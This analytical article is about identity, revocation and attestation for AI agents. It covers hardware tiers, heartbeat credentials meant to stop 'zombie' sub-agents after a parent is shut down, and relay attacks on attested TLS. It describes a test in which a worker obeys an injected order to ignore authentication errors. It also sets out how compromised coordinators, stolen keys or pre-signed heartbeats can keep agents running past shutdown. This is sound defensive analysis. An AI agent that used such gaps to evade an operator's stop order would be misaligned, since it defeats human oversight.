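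*Selective disclosure* entrusts this list to the issuer. In the second mode of the email draft, the issuer signs a new statement for each message, and the agent chooses what it reveals, perhaps only that its key is in a physical TPM. Recipients cannot use these statements to link two messages. But the agent must contact the issuer for every message, so the issuer learns when and how often it writes, though not to whom or about what. Drake requires issuers to delete these request records within 24 hours. Recipients also cannot tell whether an issuer has given one chip many identities, or build up a reputation for a sender they don't recognise from one message to the next.

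*Direct anonymous attestation*, a signature scheme that TPMs can support, offers a compromise. The chip proves that it is one of many genuine chips without revealing which, and it can show each service a different but stable pseudonym. A service can then limit each chip to one account, but two services cannot match their lists of pseudonyms. As a result, reputation, good or bad, doesn't carry over between services. Services also find it harder to identify and block a chip whose key has leaked.

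### Gatekeepers and agents without approved hardware

A chip counts only if its maker's root certificate is on the governance authority's list. The email draft names Intel, AMD, Infineon, STMicroelectronics, Nuvoton and Yubico as makers that publish suitable certificates. However good a new manufacturer's chips were, its customers could not enter the top group until it persuaded the authority to add its certificate.

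The authority can also withdraw its trust in a maker. It would need to do so quickly if someone stole the maker's root key, because the thief could certify an unlimited number of chips that don't exist. Every agent that relied on that maker's hardware would then lose its tier until it qualified again, even if its own chip was sound. Drake lets an agent switch to a second device from another maker if it has one, but an agent with a single device would have to wait.

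Many legitimate agents have no suitable chip. In the May version, Drake mentions cloud functions, containers and embedded systems. That version also gives the example of a high-security financial service that accepts only the sovereign and portable tiers. If the bank adopted that rule, it would refuse the importer's agent once the importer moved it to an ordinary virtual server, even if the software and the people in charge stayed the same.

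Drake's reply is the declared tier. Basic enrolment is free at every level, and an agent with a software key can earn a reputation over time. Drake points out that years of good conduct under a software key are better evidence than a new hardware-backed identifier. But the agent must find services that will deal with it before it has a record, and those services are again exposed to attackers who can create identities for free. They will probably set low limits for all newcomers, including honest ones.

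### What has been built, and what the IETF has adopted

Drake reports a working registrar at 1id.com that handles all five tiers, a mail service that checks the proofs, and a chat platform that displays the tiers. Drake operates all three, so they show that the software runs but not that independent organisations want it. The reference registry so far implements only the commands for creating an agent's record and checking for duplicates. The registrar still uses an older procedure for TPMs, and the procedure described above is a proof of concept tested on four chips.

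IETF drafts adopted by a working group have names beginning with "draft-ietf", while individual proposals carry an author's surname. A working group has adopted the agent authentication draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which leaves hardware key storage optional. According to IAMDevBox, a technical blog, the draft accepts hardware attestation as one option for evidence about an agent's environment, alongside software hashes, statements from the hosting platform and records of how the software was built.

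Another working group is developing a way for certificate authorities to check a device's hardware before issuing a certificate. Drake calls this close prior art but says it identifies the device, whereas an agent may outlast several devices.

The individual proposals disagree about what an agent's identity should rest on:

- *Hardware.* Damodaran (2026), in *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity*, wants an agent to prove through hardware that it runs an authorised model and policy, without exposing sensitive data. Birkholz (2025), in *Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity*, would give a program a credential with a stable identifier once it has passed remote attestation.
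- *A domain name.* Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, takes this route. Drake rejects it because domain owners only lease their names, and a lapsed name can pass to somebody else.
- *A person.* Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, argues that existing systems authenticate software without connecting it to the human who authorised it.
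- *A published key.* Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, describe a "card" on which an agent states its identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and public keys. The three work at Cloudflare and Amazon.

A bank that wants its customers' agents to use hardware-backed keys would have to set that requirement itself and decide which hardware makers and registrars to trust.

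## Proof and prototype: credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

Once the bank has chosen its hardware makers and registrars, it can recognise the importer's invoice agent. The importer also has to be able to stop the agent. Suppose the agent splits its month-end work among twenty sub-agents and gives each a token for the bank. An employee notices duplicate payments and shuts the invoice agent down. The sub-agents keep running because they are separate programs, perhaps on other machines, and the bank keeps accepting their tokens.

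*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) uses the term "zombie agents" for sub-agents that keep working after their parent agent has been stopped. Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, gives the example of a coding assistant that sends out 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software. The operator stops the assistant when its patches start to contain security flaws, but the sub-agents hold one-hour tokens and keep submitting flawed code until the tokens expire. Deochake proposes that the parent agent sign a heartbeat every few seconds and that services reject any sub-agent without a recent one.

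### How long a token outlives the order to stop

Many services accept a token without checking with its issuer. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that services check tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's login system, entirely locally. Entra ID usually applies a customer's access rules only when it issues the token. If the importer cancels a sub-agent's token at the issuer, a bank that checks tokens locally will keep accepting it until it expires. Microsoft's tokens last one hour by default. A certificate that expires after five minutes would limit the exposure to at most five minutes.

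The bank could also ask the issuer whether a token is still active, using the query that *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines. If the bank sends this query with every request, a cancellation takes effect almost at once. But if it stores the answers to save time, they can be out of date. If the issuer is unreachable, the bank must either refuse everyone or accept tokens it can't check. Deochake assumes that it will accept them, though a cautious bank could refuse.

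Another option is a revocation list. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), written for the web standards body W3C, describes a format in which the issuer signs a list with one bit per credential and sets a credential's bit to 1 to revoke it. The standard list has 131,072 entries and takes up 16 kilobytes, but it compresses to a few hundred bytes if the issuer has revoked only a handful of credentials. The bank's information is only as current as its copy of the list, so the issuer can set an expiry date to limit how long the bank relies on an old copy.

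Finally, the issuer can push cancellations to services. Microsoft does this for some of its own applications and, in return, lets their tokens last up to 28 hours. The cancellation usually arrives almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Coverage is narrower for software than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main programming interface, and excludes "managed identities", the accounts that Microsoft's cloud manages for a program. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) adds that it works only if Entra ID has put the right marker in the token. Ganesan's authenticator would listen for similar messages and destroy an agent's keys when one arrived.

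| Method | Window with a working network | Window if the service is cut off from the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 60 minutes |
| Five-minute certificate | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |
| Query at every request | Almost none | None if the service refuses unchecked tokens, otherwise the token's remaining life |
| Revocation list | Until the service fetches a new list | Until the old list or the credential expires |
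| Pushed cancellation (Microsoft) | Usually short, up to 15 minutes | Up to 28 hours |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | Up to 41 seconds | Up to 41 seconds |

Deochake advertises a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, which is 3,600 seconds divided by 40. Against five-minute certificates the improvement is 7.5-fold.

Deochake also writes that existing revocation mechanisms all need a network connection, which is too strong, because a service can check a short-lived certificate offline. The agent needs a connection to renew the certificate, but an agent that depends on heartbeats also needs a connection to its parent. Longley and colleagues let the agent deliver the signed revocation list, so the service doesn't have to fetch it. An issuer that signed a new list every ten seconds, each valid for thirty, would achieve roughly the same window as the heartbeat. The heartbeat has more modest advantages.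 One signature keeps all of a parent's children active, whereas 40-second certificates would have to be reissued constantly for each child. Each parent can also control its own children without a central issuer.

### Keys, heartbeats and proofs

Every agent in Deochake's scheme has an identity key pair (*sk*, *pk*) for signing its own requests and a heartbeat key pair (*hsk*, *hpk*). It also has a derivation key, *cdk*, from which it makes keys for its children. The agent computes the other private keys from *sk*:

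*hsk* = Derive(*sk*, "heartbeat")

*cdk* = Derive(*sk*, "children")

Derive is a one-way function. It always gives the same output for the same input, and nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the input. When the invoice agent launches a sub-agent with the identifier *id*, it computes a private key for the child and a binding value *b*:

*sk*(child) = Derive(*cdk*(parent), *id*)

*b* = Hash(*hpk*(parent) followed by *id*)

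The child's credential contains *id*, the child's public key and *b*, which ties the child to one parent's heartbeats.

The parent calculates the child's private key and has to send it to the child, so the parent and anyone who intercepts the key can sign as the child. This fits badly with the hardware designs in which a key is generated inside a chip and never leaves it.

The parent divides time into epochs of length Δh. At time *t*, the epoch number *e* is *t*/Δh rounded down. With Δh = 10 seconds, epoch 123 runs from second 1,230 to second 1,240. To make a heartbeat, the parent signs Hash(*hpk* followed by *e*) with *hsk* and sends the signature to its children, along with *e* and *hpk*. The whole message is 168 bytes and is the same for every child.

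A sub-agent then logs in to the bank as follows:

1. The bank sends a random challenge *c*.
2. The child signs *c*, the epoch number and the heartbeat's signature with its own key. It sends this signature together with its credential and the heartbeat.
3. The bank works out the current epoch from its own clock. It rejects the heartbeat if more than *W*max/Δh epochs have passed since the heartbeat's epoch, where *W*max is the maximum age it tolerates. Without this check, the child of a stopped parent could reuse the last heartbeat for ever.
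4. The bank checks the heartbeat's signature against its stored copy of the parent's *hpk*. Otherwise the child could write its own heartbeats.
5. The bank recomputes *b*. Otherwise the child could borrow heartbeats from a different parent that is still running.
6. The bank checks the child's signature. Otherwise a copied credential and heartbeat would be enough.

These checks don't establish who issued the credential. An attacker who has seen one current heartbeat could invent an identifier, generate a key pair, compute *b* from public values and pass every check. In the OAuth version of the scheme, the bank prevents this by first checking the token's ordinary signature. The stand-alone prototype may well be vulnerable, because creating a credential took 0.0003 milliseconds, far less than the 0.05 milliseconds a signature takes.

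As printed, the age rule in step 3 also accepts heartbeats from any future epoch. In Deochake's design, a parent can order its children to shut down by broadcasting a special heartbeat with the epoch number 2⁶⁴ − 1. Under the printed rule, a child that ignored the order could keep that message and use it as a heartbeat that never expires. The test software rejected future heartbeats, so developers should copy its behaviour instead of the printed rule.

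### Deriving the 41-second bound

Suppose the importer stops the parent at time *t*(stop), and let *e* be the epoch at that moment. The last heartbeat carries the number *e* at most, and *e* began no later than the stop, so *e*Δh ≤ *t*(stop). The bank accepts this heartbeat during epoch *e* and for *W*max/Δh epochs after it. By the bank's clock, acceptance therefore ends at

(*e* + *W*max/Δh + 1) × Δh = *e*Δh + *W*max + Δh ≤ *t*(stop) + *W*max + Δh.

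If the bank's clock is slow by up to ε, it reaches that point up to ε later. The exposure window *W* therefore satisfies

*W* ≤ *W*max + Δh + ε.

With Δh = 10 seconds, *W*max = 30 seconds and ε = 1 second, the limit is 41 seconds. If the parent sends a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and stops immediately afterwards, the bank accepts that heartbeat until its clock shows 12:00:40, when the true time is 12:00:41. If the parent stops at 12:00:09 instead, acceptance ends at the same moment and the window is 32 seconds.

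The bound is measured from when somebody stops the parent, so the time taken to detect the problem adds to the exposure. If the importer's employee needs ten minutes to notice the duplicate payments, the total exposure is 641 seconds with heartbeats, 900 with five-minute certificates and 4,200 with one-hour OAuth tokens. Including detection time reduces the advantage of heartbeats over OAuth from 90-fold to less than sevenfold.

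### What the bound takes for granted

The bank's clock has to be roughly accurate. Deochake puts the error of ordinary internet time synchronisation below 100 milliseconds. In simulation, a clock 30 seconds slow stretched the window to 70 seconds, so an attacker who can set back the bank's clock can keep zombies alive. A fast clock shortens the window and can lock out legitimate agents.

For isolated systems without a reliable clock, Deochake suggests numbering the heartbeats. The service accepts a number only if it is one to three higher than the last one it received. Deochake gives a window of 30 seconds for this method, but the rule doesn't measure time. If a service last received number 97 and the parent stopped after number 100, a child could present number 100 the next day and the service would accept it.

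The bank must also have an authentic copy of *hpk* before it loses its connection. Without one, it rejects the parent's children, which is safe but inconvenient. Theft of *hsk* is worse, because the thief can sign heartbeats indefinitely and the importer has to tell every service to stop trusting *hpk*, which requires a network. Deochake therefore assumes that an HSM, TPM or TEE protects *hsk*. The identity key *sk* needs the same protection, since anyone who has it can compute *hsk* from the formula above.

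Deochake also assumes that misusing a heartbeat key in secure hardware takes a physical attack or one that exploits side effects such as power consumption. But malware on the parent's machine may still get signatures from the chip, and because a heartbeat contains no nonce, the malware could request the next day's heartbeats in advance. That is 8,640 signatures, which would take under half a second at the speed of Deochake's software and about 49 minutes on the slow TPM that Sambrook and Sovio measured. The sub-agents could then keep running for a day after the importer had unplugged the parent. To prevent this, the hardware would have to read the time from a trusted clock and refuse to sign heartbeats for future times.

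### Testing the protocol

Deochake implemented the protocol in Python and in Rust, a faster language, and ran it on an Apple M2 computer. The main tests measured how long a parent's descendants could still log in after the parent was stopped.

| Test | Last successful login or first refusal | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat every 2 seconds | 7.8 s | 8 s |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 39.2 s | 40 s |
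| Three levels of agents | 8.16 s | 8 s |
| Five agents using a language model | 11.9 s | 20 s |
| 49 agents in four levels | 16.0 s | 20 s |

The 39.2-second result closely matches the derivation, which is expected because the test mostly checks the program's arithmetic. Deochake counts the three-level test as a pass, although it exceeded its limit by 0.16 seconds. The excess may only be the delay before the next login attempt.

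The protocol takes little computing time. In the Rust version, making a heartbeat, creating a proof and checking it took 0.26 milliseconds in total. Checking one proof took about 0.21 milliseconds even as the number of children rose from 10 to 10,000. These tests used software keys on a single computer, so the figures exclude network and hardware chip delays.

In other tests, agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to review code, query databases and run commands in a sandbox. These tests were of the protocol, and the model's ability doesn't affect whether a service refuses a call. But a faster agent can make more calls, and so do more damage, in the same 40 seconds before the refusal.

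Deochake had five workers make continuous tool calls, then killed the agent in charge of them. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake recorded. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that, though even 48 calls could do serious harm if each one were a payment. Both groups made about four calls per second, and at that rate the OAuth workers would have made about 14,000 calls before their tokens expired.

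Another test gave a worker an injected instruction to ignore all authentication errors and continue. When the only defence was a safety filter inside the agent, the worker made 20 successful calls after its parent's shutdown. With heartbeats, all 10 of its calls failed. The worker obeyed the attacker in both cases, but heartbeats stopped it because the service enforced them. An expired OAuth token would have stopped the worker just as well, so the test provides little evidence about how heartbeats compare with other credentials. It also covers only calls made after the window had closed, not what an injected worker can do while its parent is alive.

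The test with 49 agents had one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, all 48 others lost access within 16 seconds.

### False denials when heartbeats get lost

A legitimate child also loses access if its heartbeats fail to arrive. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 epochs, with a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a tolerance of 30 seconds. A child that has been receiving heartbeats must miss four in a row before the service refuses it. If the network loses each message independently with probability *p*, the chance of losing four in a row is *p*⁴, or 0.01% at a 10% loss rate. The simulation produced 0.15%, fifteen times the calculated figure.

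Deochake presents the two numbers together without explaining the gap. The likeliest cause is the start of the simulation. A child that misses its very first heartbeat has no older one to fall back on, so the service refuses it until one arrives. On average this costs each child *p*/(1 − *p*) epochs. Spread over 100 epochs and added to *p*⁴, it reproduces the simulated figures well:

| Messages lost | Four in a row (*p*⁴) | With missed first heartbeats added | Simulated |
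|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.0006% | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.16% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 0.81% | 1.24% | 1.24% |

At 1% loss in the simulation, the service refused some logins even though no child missed more than one heartbeat in a row, so four consecutive losses cannot explain the refusals. The parent can fix this by including a current heartbeat when it hands over the credential.

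Assuming independent losses is optimistic, because real networks tend to fail for everyone at once and stay down for a while. In a separate simulation, agents forwarded heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded to three others, about 11% of the agents had no route to the parent and never received a heartbeat, however reliable the connections were. Forwarding to five others removed the problem in that simulated network of 100 agents.

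### A thief with a child's key

Deochake also copied a child's private key and current heartbeat and used them alongside the real child. The service accepted both the copy and the real child while the parent kept sending heartbeats, and refused both 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped. Deochake compares this with the 3,600-second lifetime of an OAuth token and reports a 295-fold reduction in exposure. But 3,600 divided by 13.2 is 273, and a 295-fold reduction would require 12.2 seconds.

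The more serious problem is that the 3,600 seconds start when the token is issued, while the 13.2 seconds start only when the parent shuts down. If nobody notices the theft, the parent keeps sending heartbeats and the thief keeps using them. Deochake recommends tokens that last 24 hours, reasoning that the heartbeat limits them anyway. A thief who steals such a token and its key, and can keep obtaining heartbeats, may have access for a full day. An ordinary token would expire after an hour unless the thief could renew it.

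A thief can get a fresh heartbeat from any of the children or by listening to unencrypted traffic, because the parent sends the same message to all its children and each child passes it to every service it logs in to. This also weakens Deochake's method for dismissing a single child, in which the parent stops sending heartbeats to that child but keeps sending them to its siblings. The dismissed child can take a heartbeat from a sibling and still pass all the checks, because its binding value hasn't changed. Including a signed list of dismissed children in each heartbeat would fix this.

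Keeping the child's key in hardware would stop the thief from copying it, if the scheme's way of creating child keys allowed that. For software keys, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests limiting how many times an agent can renew its five-minute token, so that neither the agent nor a thief can extend it forever. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes limiting the number of operations instead of the time. The importer could give each sub-agent a credential for ten payments, and a zombie or thief could then make at most ten. The services would have to share one count, because three services counting separately while offline could accept thirty payments in total.

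### A compromised agent in the middle

Suppose the invoice agent runs three coordinators, and each coordinator runs several workers. Deochake promises that stopping the invoice agent disables every agent below it, even if some of them are compromised. In the printed procedure, however, when a worker logs in, the bank checks only the heartbeat of the worker's parent, which is the coordinator.

An attacker who controls a coordinator can exploit this. After the invoice agent stops, the coordinator loses its own access within 41 seconds, but it can keep signing for its workers with its own heartbeat key. The bank receives a fresh heartbeat from the right parent and lets the workers in. The coordinator could even start new workers, because it can derive their keys. Honest coordinators cause a smaller problem. If each one stops signing only when its own heartbeats have expired, its workers can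 stay active for two windows, or up to 82 seconds.

Deochake may have intended a stricter check. According to the paper's discussion of limitations, the number of signature checks grows with the depth of the hierarchy, which suggests that the bank verifies a heartbeat from every ancestor. The 49-agent test is consistent with this reading, because the lowest level lost access after 15.4 seconds, no later than the coordinators. Checking every ancestor's heartbeat would stop the compromised coordinator, because it can't sign for the invoice agent. But a developer who followed the printed algorithm would leave the vulnerability in place, and Deochake reports no test in which a coordinator kept signing after the root had stopped.

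Checking the whole chain also makes offline use harder, because the bank needs an authentic heartbeat key for every ancestor, including coordinators that the invoice agent created a minute ago. If the bank lost its connection before learning about a new coordinator, it would have to refuse that coordinator's workers.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, warn about the same kind of leak. Cancelling an agent's authority may not stop its grandchild from later presenting a stored permission. They require every sensitive action to pass through a gatekeeper that checks the agent's full ancestry against a central record of cancellations and refuses the action if it can't get current information. This covers compromised agents at any level but rules out the offline operation that Deochake wanted.

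Some agents also work for more than one parent. A currency-conversion agent might serve both the invoice agent and the importer's payroll agent, and if one of them is stopped, it should keep working for the other. *VERA* (2026) requires that an agent stay active as long as it has at least one valid line of authority. Deochake's credential names a single parent, so the shared agent would need a separate credential for each parent.

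### Payments the bank has already accepted

On Monday a sub-agent schedules a payment for Friday. The importer stops the invoice agent on Tuesday, and within 41 seconds the sub-agent can't log in. The bank still pays on Friday, because it checked the credential on Monday and has no reason to check it again.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies such leftovers, including queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and further credentials that an agent has passed on. Some may remain even after a successful cancellation message, a revoked token and a stopped process. In the paper's tests, a scheduled action still went ahead in both runs where the operator only cancelled the task, and in one where the operator only withdrew the authority behind it. It failed in both runs where the service also checked that authority at the moment of acting.

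Their protocol builds on this result. The operator first withdraws the authority in a central record. Each service then blocks any action that depends on it, and reports what it had already accepted and what it passed to other services. A coordinator compares the reports, because a message can be in transit between two services whose queues are both empty. The outcome is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate", and a missing report never counts as success. The protocol requires every service involved to cooperate. A heartbeat credential requires less cooperation, but it limits only when an agent can start new actions.

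### Short windows and outages

With Deochake's recommended settings, the importer's sub-agents stop after about 40 seconds without heartbeats. The bank can't distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a broken cable. Microsoft experimented with shorter token lifetimes and found that they made services less reliable without eliminating the risks. This is one reason it moved to 28-hour tokens with pushed cancellations. Microsoft also says that renewing tokens less often helps make its Power Platform products more resilient.

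An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 shows what can happen when leases aren't renewed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a fault in internet address records made the DynamoDB database unreachable for more than two and a half hours. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and has to check in every few minutes. Those check-ins depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but AWS couldn't start new ones on servers without a lease.

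The database recovered at 2:25 a.m., and the management software began renewing leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart machines, and the last leases returned at 5:28, three hours after the database recovered. Meanwhile, credentials had expired on some computers running Redshift, a data-analysis service. Automatic repair software tried to replace those computers but couldn't while new machines were unavailable. AWS restored the last affected Redshift customers more than 25 hours after the database recovered.

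Heartbeats would avoid the queue of individual renewals, because a parent can revive all its children with one message when the connection returns. But they would also have stopped every running agent within a minute. AWS's leases controlled only changes to its machines, so programs that were already running continued without them.

Deochake offers three ways to reduce the effect: sending heartbeats by several routes, signing some in advance, and letting services accept older ones for a grace period. Separate routes help only if they don't fail together. The other two lengthen the exposure window. With three heartbeats signed in advance, the limit on that window rises from 41 to 71 seconds. The importer would have to distribute about 940 heartbeats in advance to keep its agents running through an outage as long as DynamoDB's, and a zombie could use the same heartbeats for more than two and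 a half hours.

Each service the importer uses applies its own limit on a heartbeat's age. The bank could require heartbeats no more than 30 seconds old for payments, while the mail provider accepts them up to an hour old. During an outage, the sub-agents could then keep reading and matching invoices while payments wait.

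## Protocol analysis: repeating attestation inside a live connection

A recent heartbeat shows the bank that the importer hadn't stopped the invoice agent, but it doesn't show that the agent's software is unchanged. Suppose the agent connects to the bank at nine and keeps the connection open all day. If an employee switches the agent to a different model at noon, it can still renew its tokens. To detect the change, the bank needs a new attestation report and must be sure that the report describes the machine at the other end of this connection.

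An IETF working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), is trying to standardise this for connections that use the encryption protocol TLS. Its participants broadly agree on the goal but disagree about the method.

### When to ask again, and what to measure

Jiang and Wang (2025) explain why agents need repeated checks in a short draft for the group, *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*. Ordinary server software changes mainly during planned maintenance, but an operator may update an agent's model, tools or policies in the middle of a connection. Jiang and Wang therefore require that a service be able to obtain a fresh report on the platform and the agent's current configuration before any high-impact operation, preferably without setting up a new connection. Reports should also expire after a set period, and expiry or a detected change should trigger a new report.

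*Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), which became the group's use-cases document, includes both requirements and gives payments, configuration changes and privileged commands as examples of high-impact operations. It also acknowledges that more frequent checks can shorten the gap between measuring a machine and relying on the result, but can't remove it.

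A new report helps only if something has measured the software again. Intel's TDX, which shields whole virtual machines, has registers that software inside the machine can update while it runs. AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, records a measurement only at launch, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025). A fresh AMD report would therefore contain a new nonce but the same hash as at nine o'clock. The agent's program could add a hash of its current configuration to the report's user-data field, but the bank would then have to trust that program to report its own changes correctly.

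*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate background program to repeat attestation for applications that call a small protected environment for sensitive work. On each call, the program hashes the application's code again and a TPM signs evidence about the host. This can expose an altered application, provided the attacker hasn't taken over the Linux kernel or the background program, which Sasaki and colleagues assume stay intact. They also cite earlier experiments on the Linux measurement system they build on, in which researchers found five ways to evade detection and ordinary system updates caused false alarms.

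### What frequent checks cost

Rezabek and colleagues timed 500 reports from each of several kinds of hardware. On average, a physical TPM took about 550 milliseconds per report and a virtual one about 300. They call the physical chip an order of magnitude slower, but these averages differ by less than a factor of two. The table applies their figures to an agent that makes 50 tool calls per job. It also includes a much faster result from *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), measured on a server with a Hygon processor.

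| Source of the report | Time per report | Share of time used by a check every 10 s | Delay over 50 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical TPM | 0.55 s | 5.5% | 27.5 s |
| Virtual TPM | 0.3 s | 3% | 15 s |
| Intel TDX, local server | 1.1 s | 11% | 55 s |
| Intel TDX, Google's cloud | 0.05 s | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| Hygon CSV | 0.0034 s | 0.03% | 0.17 s |

These times cover only the making of the report. The network and the verifier add more.

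Checking one agent every ten seconds requires 8,640 reports a day, which would take a physical TPM 79 minutes to produce. At that rate, one chip could serve at most 18 agents, with no time left to sign anything else. Checking every tool call could require more time than a physical TPM has. The five workers in Deochake's heartbeat test together made about four calls a second, which would need 2.2 seconds of TPM time every second. A single virtual TPM couldn't keep up either. Rezabek and colleagues "do not expect regular calls" and envisage one report per client interaction.

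Even a ten-second schedule leaves an attacker time to send payments, so it is better to use the chip to check before each payment. If the importer pays 200 invoices a day, a physical TPM would spend 110 seconds of that day on reports, and the agent could read and match invoices without waiting. This favours the trigger that Jiang and Wang propose. That trigger reduces the importer's privacy if an outside company appraises the reports, because the company would learn when the importer makes each payment.

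### Relay and diversion

Suppose the bank's computer opens a connection to the invoice agent to collect the day's payment instructions. In TLS terms the bank is the client and the agent's TEE is the server. The connection begins with a handshake:

1. The bank sends a nonce and a key share *g*ˣ, keeping *x* secret.
2. The agent sends its own key share *g*ʸ, keeping *y* secret. Both sides can now compute *g*ˣʸ, from which they derive their encryption keys. An eavesdropper who sees only the two shares can't.
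3. The agent signs the messages so far with its private signing key. Otherwise an attacker in the middle could run one key exchange with the bank and another with the agent, and read everything.

Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this. In the designs that researchers broke in 2026, the server sends the report during the handshake.

In a relay attack on attested TLS, the bank's connection ends at the attacker's machine, which passes on a report from the importer's machine. The bank then sends its data to the attacker, who can also supply false payment instructions. A nonce alone doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it.

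Many designs try to prevent this by putting a hash of the agent's public signing key in the report. The attacker can still fetch the report but can't produce the signature in step 3. However, an attacker with a stolen copy of the private signing key can choose a new *y*, sign the exchange with the bank, and present the genuine agent's report for that key. Because the attacker knows *y*, they can read the whole connection.

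In a diversion attack, as *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes it, two TEEs run identical software on different machines, and the attacker steers the client to the wrong one. If the attacker owns that machine, they can physically tamper with it. Linking the report more tightly to the connection doesn't help, because both belong to the same machine. The bank needs to know who owns the machine, for instance from a certificate that ties the chip to its owner.

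### Seven bindings, seven failures

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analysed relay attacks with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The model lets the attacker read, block and alter network messages. It also allows for weak cryptography, but the published flaws don't depend on that. Sardar and colleagues tried seven values that a TEE could put in the report's user-data field:

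| Value in the report | Where it was in use |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI service, at first |
| Separate attestation nonce | None named |
| Early exporter (computed from the client's first message) | None named |
| Server's public key | None named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's revised design |
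| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft, since withdrawn |

Sardar and colleagues tested, at three levels, whether a report ties the client and the server to the same secret. If the client accepts report *r* on a connection with secret *a*, and the server issued *r* on a connection with secret *b*, then *a* must equal *b*. The secret is *g*ˣʸ at level 1, the client's key for encrypting the end of the handshake at level 2, and the client's key for the data that follows at level 3. Success at a higher level implies success at the lower ones.

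All seven values failed at level 1. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) states that none of the products tied its report to the TLS connection at all. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack, and one of the firm's reviewers confirmed to Sardar that the review used no formal methods.

The model covers only servers that prove themselves to clients, and only full handshakes, not resumed ones. AI agents are the motivating example, but the affected products serve confidential computing more generally.

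### What the attacker must already hold

The Cocos AI flaw, listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. Cocos AI lets several parties compute on confidential data inside TEEs. According to the catalogue entry reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker must extract the server's ephemeral TLS private key (the signing key from step 3) and intercept the connection. Physical access or a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from signals such as timing and power use, might expose the key. Since Cocos AI created a new key for every connection, the attacker had to extract it before the handshake finished.

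This attack is hard to carry out, and its published severity score of 7.5 out of 10 may be too high. An April analysis in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the attack as local and highly complex, and its ratings give a score of 6.3 under the standard formula. The March entry in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) records no exploitation.

An attacker who can read a key from the TEE's memory may also be able to read the invoices there, in which case a relay attack would gain them little more. Sakurai similarly argues that a relay attack requires a physical attack if the report includes the server's key. That argument leaves out bugs in the program inside the TEE, which can leak keys without anyone touching the hardware. Sardar and colleagues also point out that an operator may load the key into the TEE from outside, which leaves someone else with a copy.

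*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft that had reached version 28 by September, now extends the stolen-key assumption to keys that an attacker can predict or that a machine generates twice. This can happen because of poor randomness, a cloned or restored random-number generator, faulty firmware or malicious set-up. The draft's example is a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. The draft acknowledges that this doesn't show a break of any particular attested TLS product.

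The September draft also lists 14 published vulnerability notices with severities of up to 10. Three describe the original Cocos AI flaw, and some of the others do not concern relays. The most severe, from Edgeless Systems, concerns policies that fail to detect some substituted software images. Another covers a Cocos AI verifier that accepted reports with an empty user-data field. Both bugs are serious, but they could occur regardless of when the report is sent, so they are weak evidence against sending it during the handshake.

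Sardar and colleagues also compare scores across the field and conclude that attested TLS is one of its weakest links. Their comparison gives no score to some physical attacks that extract keys from TEEs, because chip makers don't promise that their products will resist such attacks. The relay attack therefore ranks above attacks that could supply the key it needs.

### The Cocos AI response

In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accepted the finding on the company's behalf. The company's attestation report showed that a real TEE had generated a certain public key, but the report wasn't linked to the key exchange. They maintained that the protocol was secure as long as the private key never left the TEE, and that an attacker still couldn't forge a report or change the measured software unnoticed. But they agreed that a design shouldn't depend entirely on one assumption.

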